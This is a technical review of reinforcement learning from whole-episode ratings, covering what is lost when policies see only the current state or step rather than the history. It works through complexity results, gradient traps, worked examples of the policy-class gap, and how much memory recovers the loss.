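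Elahi and colleagues motivate this test with the biases of human raters, but random scores are a mild form of error. With four levels and 10% noise, a trajectory worth 3 gets an average score of 2.85, and one worth 0 gets 0.15. All differences between average scores shrink by a tenth, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A rater who overlooked one of the coins, or who judged mainly by the last few steps, could change the ranking, and more episodes wouldn't correct that.

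Neither the paper nor its supplement compares the learned policy with a history-dependent one, or even with one that uses the step number, so the learning curves can't show how much the restriction to Markovian policies lowers the score. If a curve levels off below the top score, the cause could be the slipping, noise in the rater's scores, a search that got stuck on a worse policy, or a policy that can't take into account the coins already collected.

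The missing comparison with the best history-dependent policy would have been easy to make. Adding the eight possible combinations of coins to the state makes ordinary dynamic programming work again, with a table of only 64 × 8 × 50 = 25,600 values. This would give the exact expected score of the best history-dependent policy. Subtracting the score at the end of the learning curve would then give an upper limit, apart from sampling error, on how much the restriction to Markovian policies lowers the best achievable expected score.

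### Reaching a moving goal

Chatterji and colleagues ran a simpler experiment, using REINFORCE to train a policy directly on good-or-bad labels. They fitted no reward model and used no optimism, so the experiment doesn't test the algorithms for which they prove regret bounds.

Chatterji and colleagues trained an agent that moves up, down, left or right on a 10-by-15 grid for 30 steps. Each episode has a random starting cell and a random goal cell. The episode's label is 1 if the agent spends the last three steps on the goal or a cell next to it, and 0 otherwise. The policy is a neural network with ten hidden layers of four units each. It receives the coordinates of the agent and the goal but not the step number. Each update uses 30 episodes. Averaging over 40 runs, they found that the agent learned a good policy.

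This approach needs far more labels per update than the loop with a reward model. A human rater would have to score 30 episodes for every small change to the policy. Many of the early ratings would also be wasted. An agent that moves at random is near the goal for the last three steps in only about one episode in 120, so nearly four out of five batches of 30 would contain no good label. The gradient estimate from such a batch is exactly zero.

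The label is a product of three successes, which allows a backward recursion. It is not a sum over steps, because two good steps out of the last three earn nothing. The task also doesn't require memory. If there are no walls or slips, the agent is never more than 23 moves from the goal, so it can always arrive in time and then step back and forth between the goal and a neighbouring cell until the episode ends. A stationary policy can do this and earn a good label every time, so the policy-class gap in this experiment is zero.

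## Does the restriction make the best policy easy to find?

Elahi and colleagues write that limiting the search to Markovian policies "simplifies the problem". The restriction makes a policy small enough to store and its gradient easier to estimate, but it doesn't ensure that an algorithm will find the best Markovian policy. They don't prove that the algorithm they use in practice will find it.

A stationary policy for the grid is a table of only 256 numbers, and it also makes better use of the data than a table of histories would. A batch of 50 simulated episodes contains 2,500 moves, or about 39 per grid cell. In a table of histories, nearly every row after the first few steps would get at most one move. When Prajapat and colleagues trained an agent to choose where to measure the density of gorilla nests, Markovian policies scored as well as history-dependent ones and needed fewer samples.

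### A score that hides a famous hard problem

Suppose an agent moves around a network of n points, where lines connect some pairs of points. The state is the agent's current point, each action follows a line to another point, and nothing is random. The episode lasts n − 1 moves, and the score is 1 if the agent visits every point exactly once and 0 otherwise.

A route that earns the 1 is a Hamiltonian path, and deciding whether a network has one is NP-hard. If such a path exists from the starting point, a Markovian policy can follow it by storing which point to visit after each one. If not, every policy scores 0. An algorithm that always found the best Markovian policy could therefore be used to decide whether the path exists, by running the policy and checking its score.

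Each point comes up only once, so the policy doesn't need the step number, and the problem is equally hard for stationary and time-dependent policies. Settling for a nearly best policy doesn't make the problem easier. If an algorithm guaranteed even 1% of the best expected score, a few hundred runs of its policy would almost certainly reveal the path.

Memory makes no difference here, because an agent whose moves never fail can plan its whole route in advance. The difficulty comes from the score, not the size of the policy.

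### When the restriction makes an easy problem hard

In other tasks, the best policy of any kind is easy to find and the best Markovian policy is not. Suppose the agent first sees one of m equally likely requests, such as "open the window, or turn off the lamp, or lock the door". It then walks through n rooms with one switch in each and sets every switch to one of two positions. It scores 1 if it has done at least one of the three things requested.

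An agent that remembers the request can simply do one of the three things and score 1 every time. A Markovian policy sees only the current room, so it has to choose settings that work for as many requests as possible. Deciding whether some combination of settings meets all m requests is 3SAT, one of the best-known NP-hard problems. Flipping a coin for each switch meets 7/8 of the requests on average, if each request involves three different switches. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, even when some combination would meet every request, unless P = NP. (An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P = NP would mean that efficient algorithms exist for a huge range of problems that seem to have none.)

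Researchers have studied this difficulty since the 1980s in **partially observable** Markov decision processes (POMDPs), where the agent sees only part of the state. The request task is a POMDP in which the request is hidden. The coin task is also a POMDP if the state includes the coins collected but the policy sees only the cell. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) credit Littman's 1994 paper with showing that the problem is NP-complete for deterministic policies that use only the latest observation.

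Later results closed off several ways round this:

- *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best score, for either stationary or time-dependent policies, unless P = NP.
- *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) extends Littman's result to deterministic policies with a fixed amount of memory.
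- Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove that the problem stays NP-hard for a forgetful agent even if a game is only three moves deep, counting chance moves, and no decision comes up twice.

Elahi and colleagues are still right about the worst case. According to *My Brain is Full* (2013), finding the best policy of any kind in a POMDP is PSPACE-hard, and limiting the policy's memory reduces the difficulty to NP-hard, which most computer scientists believe is easier. But in a particular task, such as the one with the requests, the restriction can make the search harder.

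These are also worst cases, and many real problems are easier. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) describes a large benchmark where integer programming found memoryless policies that came within 20% of the best possible score on 60% of the problems.

### Does the best Markovian policy need to be random?

A time-dependent Markovian policy never needs to randomise. Prajapat and colleagues prove this for any score, using the fact that an agent can be in a given cell at a given step at most once per episode. The probability of a trajectory is a product, and the policy's rule for that cell and step appears in it at most once. If all other rules stay fixed, the expected score is therefore

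J = c_0 + Σ_a π_h(a | s) · c_a

where c_0 and the c_a don't depend on this rule. This is linear in the action probabilities, so giving probability 1 to the action with the largest c_a can't lower the score. Doing the same for every cell and step in turn produces a deterministic policy at least as good as the original.

The restriction makes the search finite but still very long, since the grid has 4^3200, or about 10^1926, deterministic time-dependent policies. Choosing the rules one at a time in a backward pass also doesn't work, because each c_a depends on the rules for earlier steps as well as later ones.

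Determinism also means that some additive reward has the same best Markovian policy as the original score. For example, the reward could be 1 whenever the agent takes the action that this policy would take. Prajapat and colleagues point out that finding such a reward is as hard as finding the policy.

The argument fails for stationary policies that can return to a state, because the same rule then applies several times in one episode and its probabilities are multiplied together. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent can face the same decision twice without knowing which time it is. Going left and then right can earn 5, and going right immediately can earn 1. A deterministic policy must choose the same direction both times, so it can earn at most 1. A policy that flips a coin each time goes left and then right a quarter of the time, for an expected score of 5/4.

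If no state can recur, deterministic policies are enough, even without the step number. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows this using Kuhn's theorem, a classical result from game theory.

Elahi and colleagues chose random policies because gradient ascent needs a policy that can change smoothly. The stationary policies they search may also need to be random to score well.

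Finding the best probabilities can be NP-hard even with only one state. Suppose a program plays 50 songs, and the listener deducts a point whenever two songs in a row are the same or similar. A stationary policy picks each song with the same probabilities throughout. If it always plays one song, it loses 49 points. If it chooses evenly among four songs, no two of which are similar, it repeats the previous song a quarter of the time and loses about 12 points on average.

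The best stationary policy chooses with equal probability from the largest possible set of songs in which no two are similar. Finding the size of that set is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard. Vlassis and colleagues also use the independent set problem to prove that finding the best fixed probabilities is NP-hard for an agent that observes nothing, in a process that continues indefinitely. But if the policy can use the step number, the playlist problem is trivial, because the policy can alternate between two dissimilar songs and lose nothing.

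### Scores with diminishing returns

The problem might be easier when the agent gets partial credit. Prajapat and colleagues study **submodular** scores, such as the one in the drone survey. With these scores, adding a state to a trajectory never raises the score by more than adding the same state to a shorter trajectory contained within it. They also assume that visiting more states never lowers the score.

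Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, provably no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best score, however small, even for these scores and even if moves never fail. The ratio of the best score to the guaranteed score must grow almost as fast as the logarithm of the best score.

The proof starts from the problem of building the cheapest road network that connects a starting point to at least one town in each of k districts. Suppose an algorithm could always find a route that reached at least 1/α as many new districts as the best route of the same length. One could run it repeatedly, ignoring the districts already reached, and each run would reach at least 1/α of the remaining districts. After about α · ln k runs, none would be left. With 1,000 districts and α = 4, this takes 28 runs.

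Together, the routes form a road network that costs at most about 2α · ln k times as much as the cheapest one. The factor of 2 allows for walking each road in both directions. Earlier work showed that no efficient algorithm can get this cost ratio much below (ln k)², so α can't be much below ln k.

*Strong and Compact Policies for Submodular Markov Decision Processes* (Rohwedder and Zenklusen, 2026) gives an algorithm that gets within a factor of order log H of the best policy's value, using a short memory and somewhat more than polynomial time. The logarithm grows slowly (ln 1,000 is about 7).

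Better guarantees exist when the score is close to additive. Let the **curvature** c be the largest share of a state's stand-alone value that it can lose because of the other states in the episode. If a state always keeps at least 80% of its value, c is 0.2. Now replace the score with the sum of the stand-alone values of the visited states. For every trajectory,

(1 − c) · sum ≤ true score ≤ sum

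Dynamic programming can find the policy with the highest expected sum. This policy's true expected score is at least 1 − c times its expected sum. No other policy has a higher expected sum, and no policy's true expected score exceeds its expected sum, so a single ordinary dynamic program finds a policy whose true expected score is at least 1 − c times the best achievable by any policy, including history-dependent ones. De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024), in *Global Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same bound for the first round of an algorithm that repeatedly replaces the score with an additive approximation and optimizes that approximation.

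Prajapat and colleagues state this bound for policy gradient too, but their proof has a gap. They compare the gradients of the true score and the sum entry by entry, and conclude that if no small change to a policy improves the true score, none improves the sum. But every change to a policy raises some probabilities and lowers others, so the comparison doesn't prove the claim, which may still be true.

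The bound guarantees nothing for the coins, because only the first visit to a coin's cell counts, so c is 1. The goal cell causes the opposite problem, because it adds a level only if the agent has all three coins. De Santi and colleagues show that when steps reinforce each other in this way, unless P = NP, the fraction that an efficient algorithm can guarantee falls towards zero as this effect gets stronger.

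Prajapat and colleagues have another positive result, for submodular scores in environments where the agent can try to jump from any state to any other. Each action has one target state. The agent reaches it with the same probability from every state, and otherwise lands on another state at random. An efficient algorithm can then find a policy that uses only the step number and achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best expected score among such policies. Ordinary gradient ascent achieves at least half of that best score if it reaches a point where no small change to the policy improves the score. On the 8-by-8 grid, an agent can move only to neighbouring cells, so neither guarantee applies.

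### How gradient ascent gets stuck

Gradient ascent can converge to a suboptimal policy even in a task with two steps and two actions. Suppose each step has one state, in which the agent chooses A or B.

| | A at step 2 | B at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A at step 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B at step 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

A Markovian policy has two parameters, the probability p of choosing A at step 1 and the probability q of choosing A at step 2. Its expected score is

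J = pq + 0.6(1 − p)(1 − q)

The slope of J with respect to p is 1.6q − 0.6, which is positive only if q is above 0.375. By symmetry, the slope with respect to q is positive only if p is above 0.375.

Suppose p and q both start at 0.3. Choosing A at step 1 is then worth 0.3, because the agent follows it with A only 30% of the time, while choosing B is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Both probabilities fall, which lowers the value of A further, and the agent settles on BB for a score of 0.6. Changing either action alone would reduce the score to 0, so the agent would have to change both at once to reach AA. Gradient ascent on p and q ends at BB whenever their starting values add up to less than 0.75, as they do for 28% of possible starting points.

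A policy that remembers its first action can have separate probabilities for choosing A after A and after B. After A, choosing A again is worth 1 and choosing B is worth 0, so the agent learns to repeat A no matter how rarely it starts with A. If the probabilities of choosing A first, after A and after B all start at 0.3, and gradient ascent takes small steps, the probability of starting with A initially falls to about 0.18. By then the agent has become much more likely to follow A with A, so starting with A becomes the better choice. Its probability then rises to 1, and the agent ends up playing AA.

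Both kinds of policy can play AA, but the memory changes the path that gradient ascent takes.

With an additive score, the Markovian policy wouldn't get stuck at BB. The scores of AB and BA would add up to 1.6, the same total as those of AA and BB. At least one of them would then be 0.8 or more, so changing a single action would improve on BB. Policy iteration is a standard method that improves a policy using the values of its states. *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* explains that, in general, this method always finds an improvement when rewards are Markovian and the policy isn't yet optimal.

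Gradient ascent has a similar guarantee. Prajapat and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Bhandari and Russo that, for additive rewards and a policy stored as a table, any policy that gradient ascent cannot improve is a best policy, under mild conditions. But the agent has to keep reaching every state. In the two-step example, even an agent whose policy has a memory would get stuck if it never started with A and would choose B after A, because it would never learn that A is the better choice after A.

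Tewolde and colleagues connect such traps to game theory. If no decision comes up twice in an episode, one can treat each decision as a separate player, with all players receiving the same score. The points where gradient ascent can stop are then the equilibria of this game, meaning the combinations of choices that no player can improve on by changing its own choice alone. BB and AA are both equilibria.

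In a simulation by Prajapat and colleagues, policy gradient missed a good Markovian policy even though one existed. The agent started in the middle of a corridor between two rooms and had just enough steps to explore both. Its moves never failed, so some time-dependent Markovian policy could explore both rooms. But the Markovian policy that policy gradient found explored mainly one side, whereas a history-dependent policy learned to explore the other room as well. Prajapat and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to discover the second room from randomly sampled episodes, so the cause may have been poor exploration instead of a local optimum like BB.

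## What is lost when the policy cannot see the history?

Even if the search always found the best Markovian policy, that policy could still score lower on average than the best history-dependent policy. Whether this policy-class gap exists depends on how much of a history-dependent policy's behaviour a Markovian policy can reproduce.

### A Markovian copy of any policy

The **occupancy** of a policy, d_h(s, a), is the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. For every history-dependent policy, some time-dependent Markovian policy has the same occupancy at every step. Mutti and colleagues take this result from Theorem 5.5.1 of Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* and write out the proof.

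To construct the Markovian policy, take all the episodes in which the original policy is in state s at step h, whatever happened before, and work out how often it takes each action:

π′_h(a | s) = d_h(s, a) / d_h(s)

Let d_h(s) be the probability of being in state s at step h. Both policies start in each state with the same probability. If they also have the same state probabilities at step h, then the copy is in state s and takes action a with probability d_h(s) · d_h(s, a) / d_h(s) = d_h(s, a), just like the original. Since the next state depends only on s and a, both policies then reach each state at step h+1 with the same probability. By induction, this holds for every step of the episode.

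Suppose a robot inspects two rooms joined by a hall. It starts in the left room with probability 0.8 and in the right room with probability 0.2, walks into the hall, and chooses a room to enter. The rater gives 1 if the robot has seen both rooms and 0 otherwise. With a memory, the robot can always enter the room where it didn't start, which means going right from the hall in 80% of episodes and left in 20%. The Markovian copy goes right and left with the same probabilities, but regardless of where the robot started.

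| Start, then choice | Score | Probability with memory | Probability for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Left, left | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Right, left | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

Under both policies, the robot starts on the left with probability 0.8 and later goes right with probability 0.8, but the policy with memory scores 1 and the copy scores 0.68. The copy matches how often each step occurs but not how often the steps occur together, which an episode score may depend on.

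The copy is not the best Markovian policy here. A robot that always goes right scores 0.8, so the gap is 0.2.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove a version of the theorem for stationary policies, in which the copy matches the expected number of visits over the whole episode instead of the occupancy at each step. They also stress that the trajectories can differ. Suppose an agent repeats an action three times and then stops. The stationary copy stops with probability 1/4 each time, so it also averages three repeats per episode, but it makes exactly three in only 11% of episodes. In general, the stationary copy can still produce every trajectory that the original policy can.

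The stationary version doesn't cover episodes of fixed length. An agent that waits at the first of two steps and leaves for good at the second makes both decisions in the same state. A stationary policy that ever leaves will sometimes leave at the first step, so on average it makes fewer than two decisions in that state. A stationary policy can therefore do worse than a time-dependent one even when the reward is additive.

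The theorem also matters for robots that learn by copying people. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that human actions in 90 simulated tasks were easiest to predict from what the robot had observed ten steps earlier, which suggests that people don't act on the current state alone. They note that a suitable Markovian policy can still replicate the person's distribution over states if the robot observes the full state and the environment is Markovian. But that policy may not replicate whole movements, which a rater sees when watching the episode.

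### When nothing is lost

With an **additive reward**, the expected total is the sum of d_h(s, a) · r_h(s, a) over all steps, states and actions. The policy affects this sum only through the occupancy d_h, so the copy of the best history-dependent policy scores as well as the original. Laroche and colleagues write that a policy's performance depends only on its occupancy and "not on the actual trajectories". This is true in their setting, where rewards are additive, but not for a general episode score.

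The theorem also limits the loss when a score is nearly additive. Suppose some sum of per-step rewards is within ε of the true score for every trajectory. Replacing the true score with this sum changes any policy's expected score by at most ε. The best history-dependent policy and its copy have the same expected sum, so their true expected scores differ by at most 2ε. For example, if a rater's scores are always within 0.1 levels of such a sum, the loss is at most 0.2 levels.

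Restricting the agent to Markovian policies also loses nothing when the score allows a backward recursion, as a product of successes does, but for a different reason. Suppose an agent flips a coin at the start of a ten-step episode and then does either everything right or everything wrong. If a single failure makes the episode worth 0, the agent scores 1/2 on average. Its Markovian copy succeeds at each step with probability 1/2, so it averages 1/1,024. But the policy that always does the right thing is also Markovian and scores 1. So a history-dependent policy can beat its Markovian copy without beating every Markovian policy.

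**Deterministic transitions** also remove the gap, provided that every episode starts in the same state and the policy can see the step number. Prajapat and colleagues prove this for any score. At least one optimal history-dependent policy is deterministic, so under these conditions it always produces the same trajectory. A policy that sees only the current state and the step number can produce that trajectory by taking the same action at each step.

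All three conditions matter. The inspection robot's moves never fail and its policy could be given a clock, but its starting room is random, and the gap is 0.2.

The gap is small if moves rarely fail. Suppose each move has its intended result with probability 1 − ε, whatever the agent does. Under every policy, an episode of H steps then has no failed moves with probability q = (1 − ε)^H. In those episodes, no policy can score more on average than the best fixed list of actions, so memory can raise the score only in the others. The gap is therefore at most (1 − q) times the difference between the highest and lowest scores. With 50 steps and one failure per thousand moves, this limit is about 5% of that difference. In the coin task, where 9% of moves fail, fewer than 1% of episodes have no failures, so the limit is more than 99% of the difference and barely constrains the gap.

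In the last case, the **state already records what the rater cares about**. If the state of the coin task included the coins collected so far, a Markovian policy with a clock would do as well as one that sees the history. The state only has to record whatever would change the best action, not everything the score depends on.

### How large can the loss be?

The largest losses come from all-or-nothing scores. Suppose the agent plays k rounds. In each round it sees one of m equally likely signals, then enters a corridor that looks the same every time, where it has to name the signal. It scores 1 if it names every signal correctly and 0 otherwise.

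With a memory, the agent always scores 1. Without one, its answer is independent of the signal, so it is right with probability 1/m in each round, whatever its policy. The rounds are independent, so its expected score is m^(−k), which is 1/1,024 with two signals and ten rounds. Showing it the step number doesn't help, because the step number carries no information about the signals.

The gap is thus nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1, and the ratio between the two scores has no upper limit. If the rater instead gave the share of rounds the agent got right, the agent without memory would score 1/m regardless of the number of rounds. With two signals, it would lose half the points instead of nearly all of them.

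A policy that cannot see the history usually loses less when the score is a good-or-bad label based on a hidden total. Suppose the total is +3 or −3 with equal probability, and both cases lead to the same state. The agent can then play safe, which leaves the total unchanged, or gamble, which adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. The logistic function turns the final total into the probability of a good label.

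| Total so far | Safe | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.953 | 0.749 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.251 |

An agent with memory plays safe when it is ahead and gambles when it is behind, and earns a good label with probability (0.953 + 0.251)/2 = 0.602. A Markovian policy has to treat both cases alike. Whether it always plays safe, always gambles, or mixes the two, its probability of a good label is 0.500, which is 0.102 lower than with memory.

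This loss depends on how much the logistic function curves over the range of totals. The next table repeats the example with other numbers in place of the 3.

| Size of each swing | With memory | Without memory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.602 | 0.500 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

The logistic function is almost a straight line over small swings, so the score is almost additive and little is lost. As the swings grow, the function approaches a threshold and the gap approaches 1/8. A rater who applies a sharp pass mark can therefore cause much more loss than one whose labels vary only slightly with the total.

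In the third example, the loss arises entirely because the policy cannot see the time step. Three cells lie in a row, with a coin in the dead end on one side and the exit on the other. The agent starts in the middle, its moves never fail, and it stays at the exit once it gets there. It scores 1 if it reaches the exit with the coin before the episode ends.

A policy with a clock goes in at step 1, back at step 2 and out at step 3, and always scores 1. A stationary policy must go towards the coin with the same probability p every time the agent is in the middle cell. The agent then leaves after exactly j trips to the coin with probability p^j · (1 − p). If there is time for at most n trips, the probability of leaving with the coin is

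p(1 − p) + p²(1 − p) + … + pⁿ(1 − p) = p − p^(n+1)

| Steps | Trips that fit | Best p | Best stationary policy | With a clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.385 | 1 |
| 50 | 24 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1 |

In the 50-step version, the best stationary policy still fails in 16% of episodes. In about 12.5% of all episodes the agent leaves at once without the coin, and in about 3.5% it keeps going back until time runs out. Extra time helps only slowly. Although the task takes three steps, the agent would need about 1,500 to succeed in 99% of episodes.

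A policy that cannot see the history can also do worse when an agent makes K attempts at a task and is scored on its best one, the setting Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) study in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*. In a version of their example, the agent has two attempts. On each, it can take a safe option that pays 1/2 with probability 0.8, or a risky one that pays 1 with probability 0.25. Even a Markovian policy that knows which attempt it is on can do no better than try each option once, for an average best result of 0.55. An agent that remembers the first result can average 0.58 by starting with the safe option, then taking the risky one if the first attempt paid and the safe one again if it didn't.

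Poiani and colleagues prove that for large K there are problems where memory raises the expected result by a factor of at least about 1.24. The loss from lacking memory is much smaller here than in the signal rounds, where one wrong answer makes the whole episode fail.

A policy also needs memory when raters dislike variation. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) weighs the average of an episode's total reward against its variance. The best policy depends on the total so far, so a search limited to deterministic Markovian policies can miss it. Suppose the rater wants the total to end near a target, and the first step adds either 1 or −1 at random. Only an agent that remembers which was added can cancel it out. In the long-run version of the problem, however, deterministic Markovian policies are enough.

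### Exploring two rooms

Mutti and colleagues study what an agent loses without access to the history when its goal is to spread its visits evenly over all states. They measure evenness by entropy, which is highest when the agent spends the same share of its time in every state.

One can apply this measure in two ways. The first averages the visits over infinitely many episodes and then computes the entropy. The result depends only on the occupancy, so a Markovian policy can do as well as one that uses the history, though it may have to randomise. The second computes the entropy within each episode and then averages the results. If an agent flips a coin each episode to choose which of two rooms to visit, its visits are perfectly even by the first method, although every episode misses a room. A person who scores one episode at a time uses something like the second method.

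For the second measure, Mutti and colleagues define the **regret-to-go**. It is the highest expected entropy that any policy can still reach given the history so far, minus the expected entropy that the agent's own policy will reach. They prove that some deterministic history-dependent policy has zero regret-to-go after every history, while Markovian policies in general do not.

The loss for the best Markovian policy also has a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the probability that the policy misses the best action, multiplied by the entropy lost through the mildest possible mistake. The upper bound uses the worst possible mistake instead.

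To find this probability, Mutti and colleagues assume in effect that the best Markovian policy is the copy of the best history-dependent one. They conclude that the best Markovian policy must randomise wherever the best action depends on the past. The inspection robot is a counterexample. The copy chooses the wrong room in 32% of episodes, while the policy that always goes right, which doesn't randomise, chooses it in only 20%.

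The conclusion also conflicts with Prajapat and colleagues' proof that at least one of the best Markovian policies with a clock is always deterministic. Mutti and colleagues' sufficient condition for a loss is that every best Markovian policy randomises, so it can be met only when the policy has no clock. Their broader point is still right, because the robot's best Markovian policy doesn't randomise yet loses 0.2.

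The example that motivates their paper has the same limitation. An agent starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to explore both. Mutti and colleagues describe the best Markovian strategy as choosing a room at random each time the agent is in the middle. They give the three outcomes (left twice, right twice and one of each) equal probabilities, but a fair coin gives one of each half the time. Under a stationary policy that goes left with probability p, the agent sees both rooms with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. A policy that also depends on the time step can go left the first time and right the second. If moves never fail, the agent then sees both rooms in every episode, as it would under a policy that uses the history.

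Mutti and colleagues ran two small experiments, each with three states and two actions.

The first, with nine steps, is a simplified version of the two rooms. The best history-dependent policy always produced the optimal trajectory, while the best stationary policy split its choices evenly in the middle state and often did worse. If moves never fail, as the history-dependent policy's consistent success suggests, adding a clock to the stationary policy would have closed this gap as well.

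In the second, River Swim, the agent has ten steps and the far state is hard to reach. Both policies reached it about equally well, but only the history-dependent policy then balanced the agent's visits to the earlier states. How to balance them depends on how long the agent took to arrive.

A clock may not be enough in River Swim, because the arrival time varies between episodes. Mutti and colleagues used stationary policies in both experiments and say that time-dependent ones give similar results in stochastic environments. They don't report separate figures, so the experiments don't show how much of the loss came from the missing clock and how much from the missing history.

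### Separating the clock from the history

In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) construct a problem and prove that its best time-dependent Markovian policy is strictly better than every stationary policy, and that some history-dependent policy is strictly better than every Markovian one.

In Santos and colleagues' example, an agent starts in one of two rooms at random, then repeatedly returns to a hall and chooses a room. Its cost is the sum of the squares of the time spent in each room, so it should divide its time equally. Their process is endless and later visits count for less, but a short version without that discount gives the same ordering of costs. Suppose the agent makes four visits, the first to a random room and the other three to rooms of its choice. The cost is 8 if it visits each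 room twice, 10 if it visits one room three times, and 16 if it visits the same room every time.

- The best stationary policy flips a fair coin in the hall, and its average cost is 10.
- The best policy with a clock follows a fixed plan, such as left, right, left. Together with the random first visit, this gives two visits to each room half the time and three to one room otherwise, for an average of 9.
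- A history-dependent policy sends the agent to the other room each time, and its cost is always 8.

The clock removes the randomness in the agent's own choices, and the memory also corrects for the random start. Moves never fail in this problem, so it confirms that Prajapat and colleagues' result depends on a fixed start.

Santos and colleagues also compared a planner that keeps track of the visits so far with a stationary policy that is optimal for the average over infinitely many episodes. The planner had a lower average cost in eight of nine combinations of task and environment, and about the same cost in the ninth. For example, when the agent had to cover a standard grid called FrozenLake evenly, the cost was 0.40 for the planner, 0.48 for the stationary policy and 0.51 for random actions.

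These differences show that history can be useful in ordinary test environments as well as in examples built for a proof. But the policy class is not the only thing that affects their size. The stationary policy was the best one for the average over many episodes, and another stationary policy might do better in a single episode. The planner was also only approximately optimal, which would make the differences too small.

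### Why the gap makes regret grow linearly

Let Δ be the policy-class gap. If an agent plays only policies from the restricted class, its regret over N episodes compared with the best policy of any kind is

N · Δ + its regret compared with the best policy in the class

The second part can't be negative, so if Δ is positive, the regret grows at least in proportion to N and eventually exceeds any bound of order √N.

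Over 6,000 episodes, the gap of 0.102 in the gambling example means about 610 fewer good labels, and the stationary policy in the 50-step dead end loses about 960 points. Early on, the gap can be hard to notice because the agent loses more through poor estimates than through its lack of memory. Suppose the gap is 0.1 per episode and the regret from learning is 10√N after N episodes. The two losses are equal after 10,000 episodes, and from then on the gap accounts for most of the total. The learning curve levels off below the best achievable score, and further ratings don't raise it.

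The √N bound of Elahi and colleagues compares the agent with the best policy of any kind. So even with a repaired proof, the bound wouldn't apply to the stationary search in their experiments unless Δ were zero.

A weaker guarantee may be possible. If the agent found the policy with the highest inflated score in the restricted class in every episode, the usual argument for optimism would apply within that class and bound the regret relative to the best stationary policy. This would require solving the restricted search exactly or nearly so, which gradient ascent doesn't guarantee.

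The same problem appears when an adversary can change the transition probabilities between episodes. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a three-state example in which the best Markovian policy falls short by a "non-vanishing gap in expected return", so the paper's algorithm searches history-dependent policies.

Whether Δ is positive in the coin task depends on the grid's layout. The task fits none of the cases without loss, because moves can slip, the policy has no clock and the state leaves out the coins. But if all three coins lie on the way to the goal, an agent that follows the route will collect them, and memory helps only when a slip carries the agent past a coin. If a coin lies in a dead end, a stationary policy has the same problem as in the three-cell example, and the loss could be much larger.

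## How much memory recovers the loss?

In the three-cell dead end, one bit of memory is enough. If a stationary policy's input includes whether the agent has the coin, the policy can move the agent inwards until it has the coin and then back outwards, which scores 1 every time.

The bit is a small example of a **memory state**, a summary of the past that the policy carries along and updates at every step. The full history is the largest memory state. It always works, but a much smaller one often does just as well. Two conditions are sufficient:

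1. The agent can compute the new memory state from the old one and the latest step.
2. The final memory state and the last state together determine the episode's score.

Write m for the memory state, u for the rule that updates it and g(s, m) for the score. The Bellman equation is then

V(h, s, m) = max over a of [ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(h+1, s′, u(m, s, a, s′)) ]

with V = g(s, m) at the end of the episode. This is the recursion over full histories, except that all pasts with the same memory state now share an entry.

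In the coin task, three bits, one for each coin, meet both conditions. The 64 positions become 512 combinations of position and collected coins, so the table is only eight times as large as for an additive reward. The bits have to record which coins the agent has, because a count can't show whether the agent is entering a coin's cell for the first time.

Other scores need more or less memory.

| What the score depends on | Memory state | Number of values |
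|---|---|---|
| Matching the colour of a light | the colour | 2 |
| Doing a double backflip | rotations so far, up to two | 3 |
| Collecting three coins | which coins the agent has | 8 |
| The worst and last pain, each from 0 to 10 | worst pain so far | 11 |
| Succeeding in at least 30 of 50 steps | successes so far | 51 |
| Visiting all 64 cells | which cells the agent has visited | 2^64, about 2 × 10^19 |

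Sometimes a policy needs even less memory than the two conditions require. For example, when the agent has to name every signal correctly, the score depends on whether it has already made a mistake. But the policy only needs to remember the current signal, because nothing the agent does after a mistake affects the score.

*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* proves a related result for agents that receive rewards at every step and may see only part of the state. The agent loses nothing if its memory state and action together determine the reward and the probability of each next observation. The proof constructs a Markovian copy of a history-dependent policy, as in the previous section, but with memory states in place of states.

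### Running totals

When a score depends only on a sum, the sum so far is a sufficient memory. Suppose that at each step the agent can play safe, which leaves its total unchanged, or gamble, which adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. The logistic function turns the final total into the probability of a good label. A backward pass over totals gives these values and best actions:

| Total so far | One step left | Two steps left |
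|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.26 (gamble) | 0.28 (gamble) |
| 0 | 0.50 (either) | 0.57 (gamble) |
| +2 | 0.88 (safe) | 0.88 (safe) |

With two steps left and a total of 0, a gamble leads to +2 or −2. The values one step later are 0.88 and 0.26, which average 0.57. Gambling is worthwhile because the agent can stop after a win and gamble again after a loss. Without memory, no policy does better than 0.50 from the same position.

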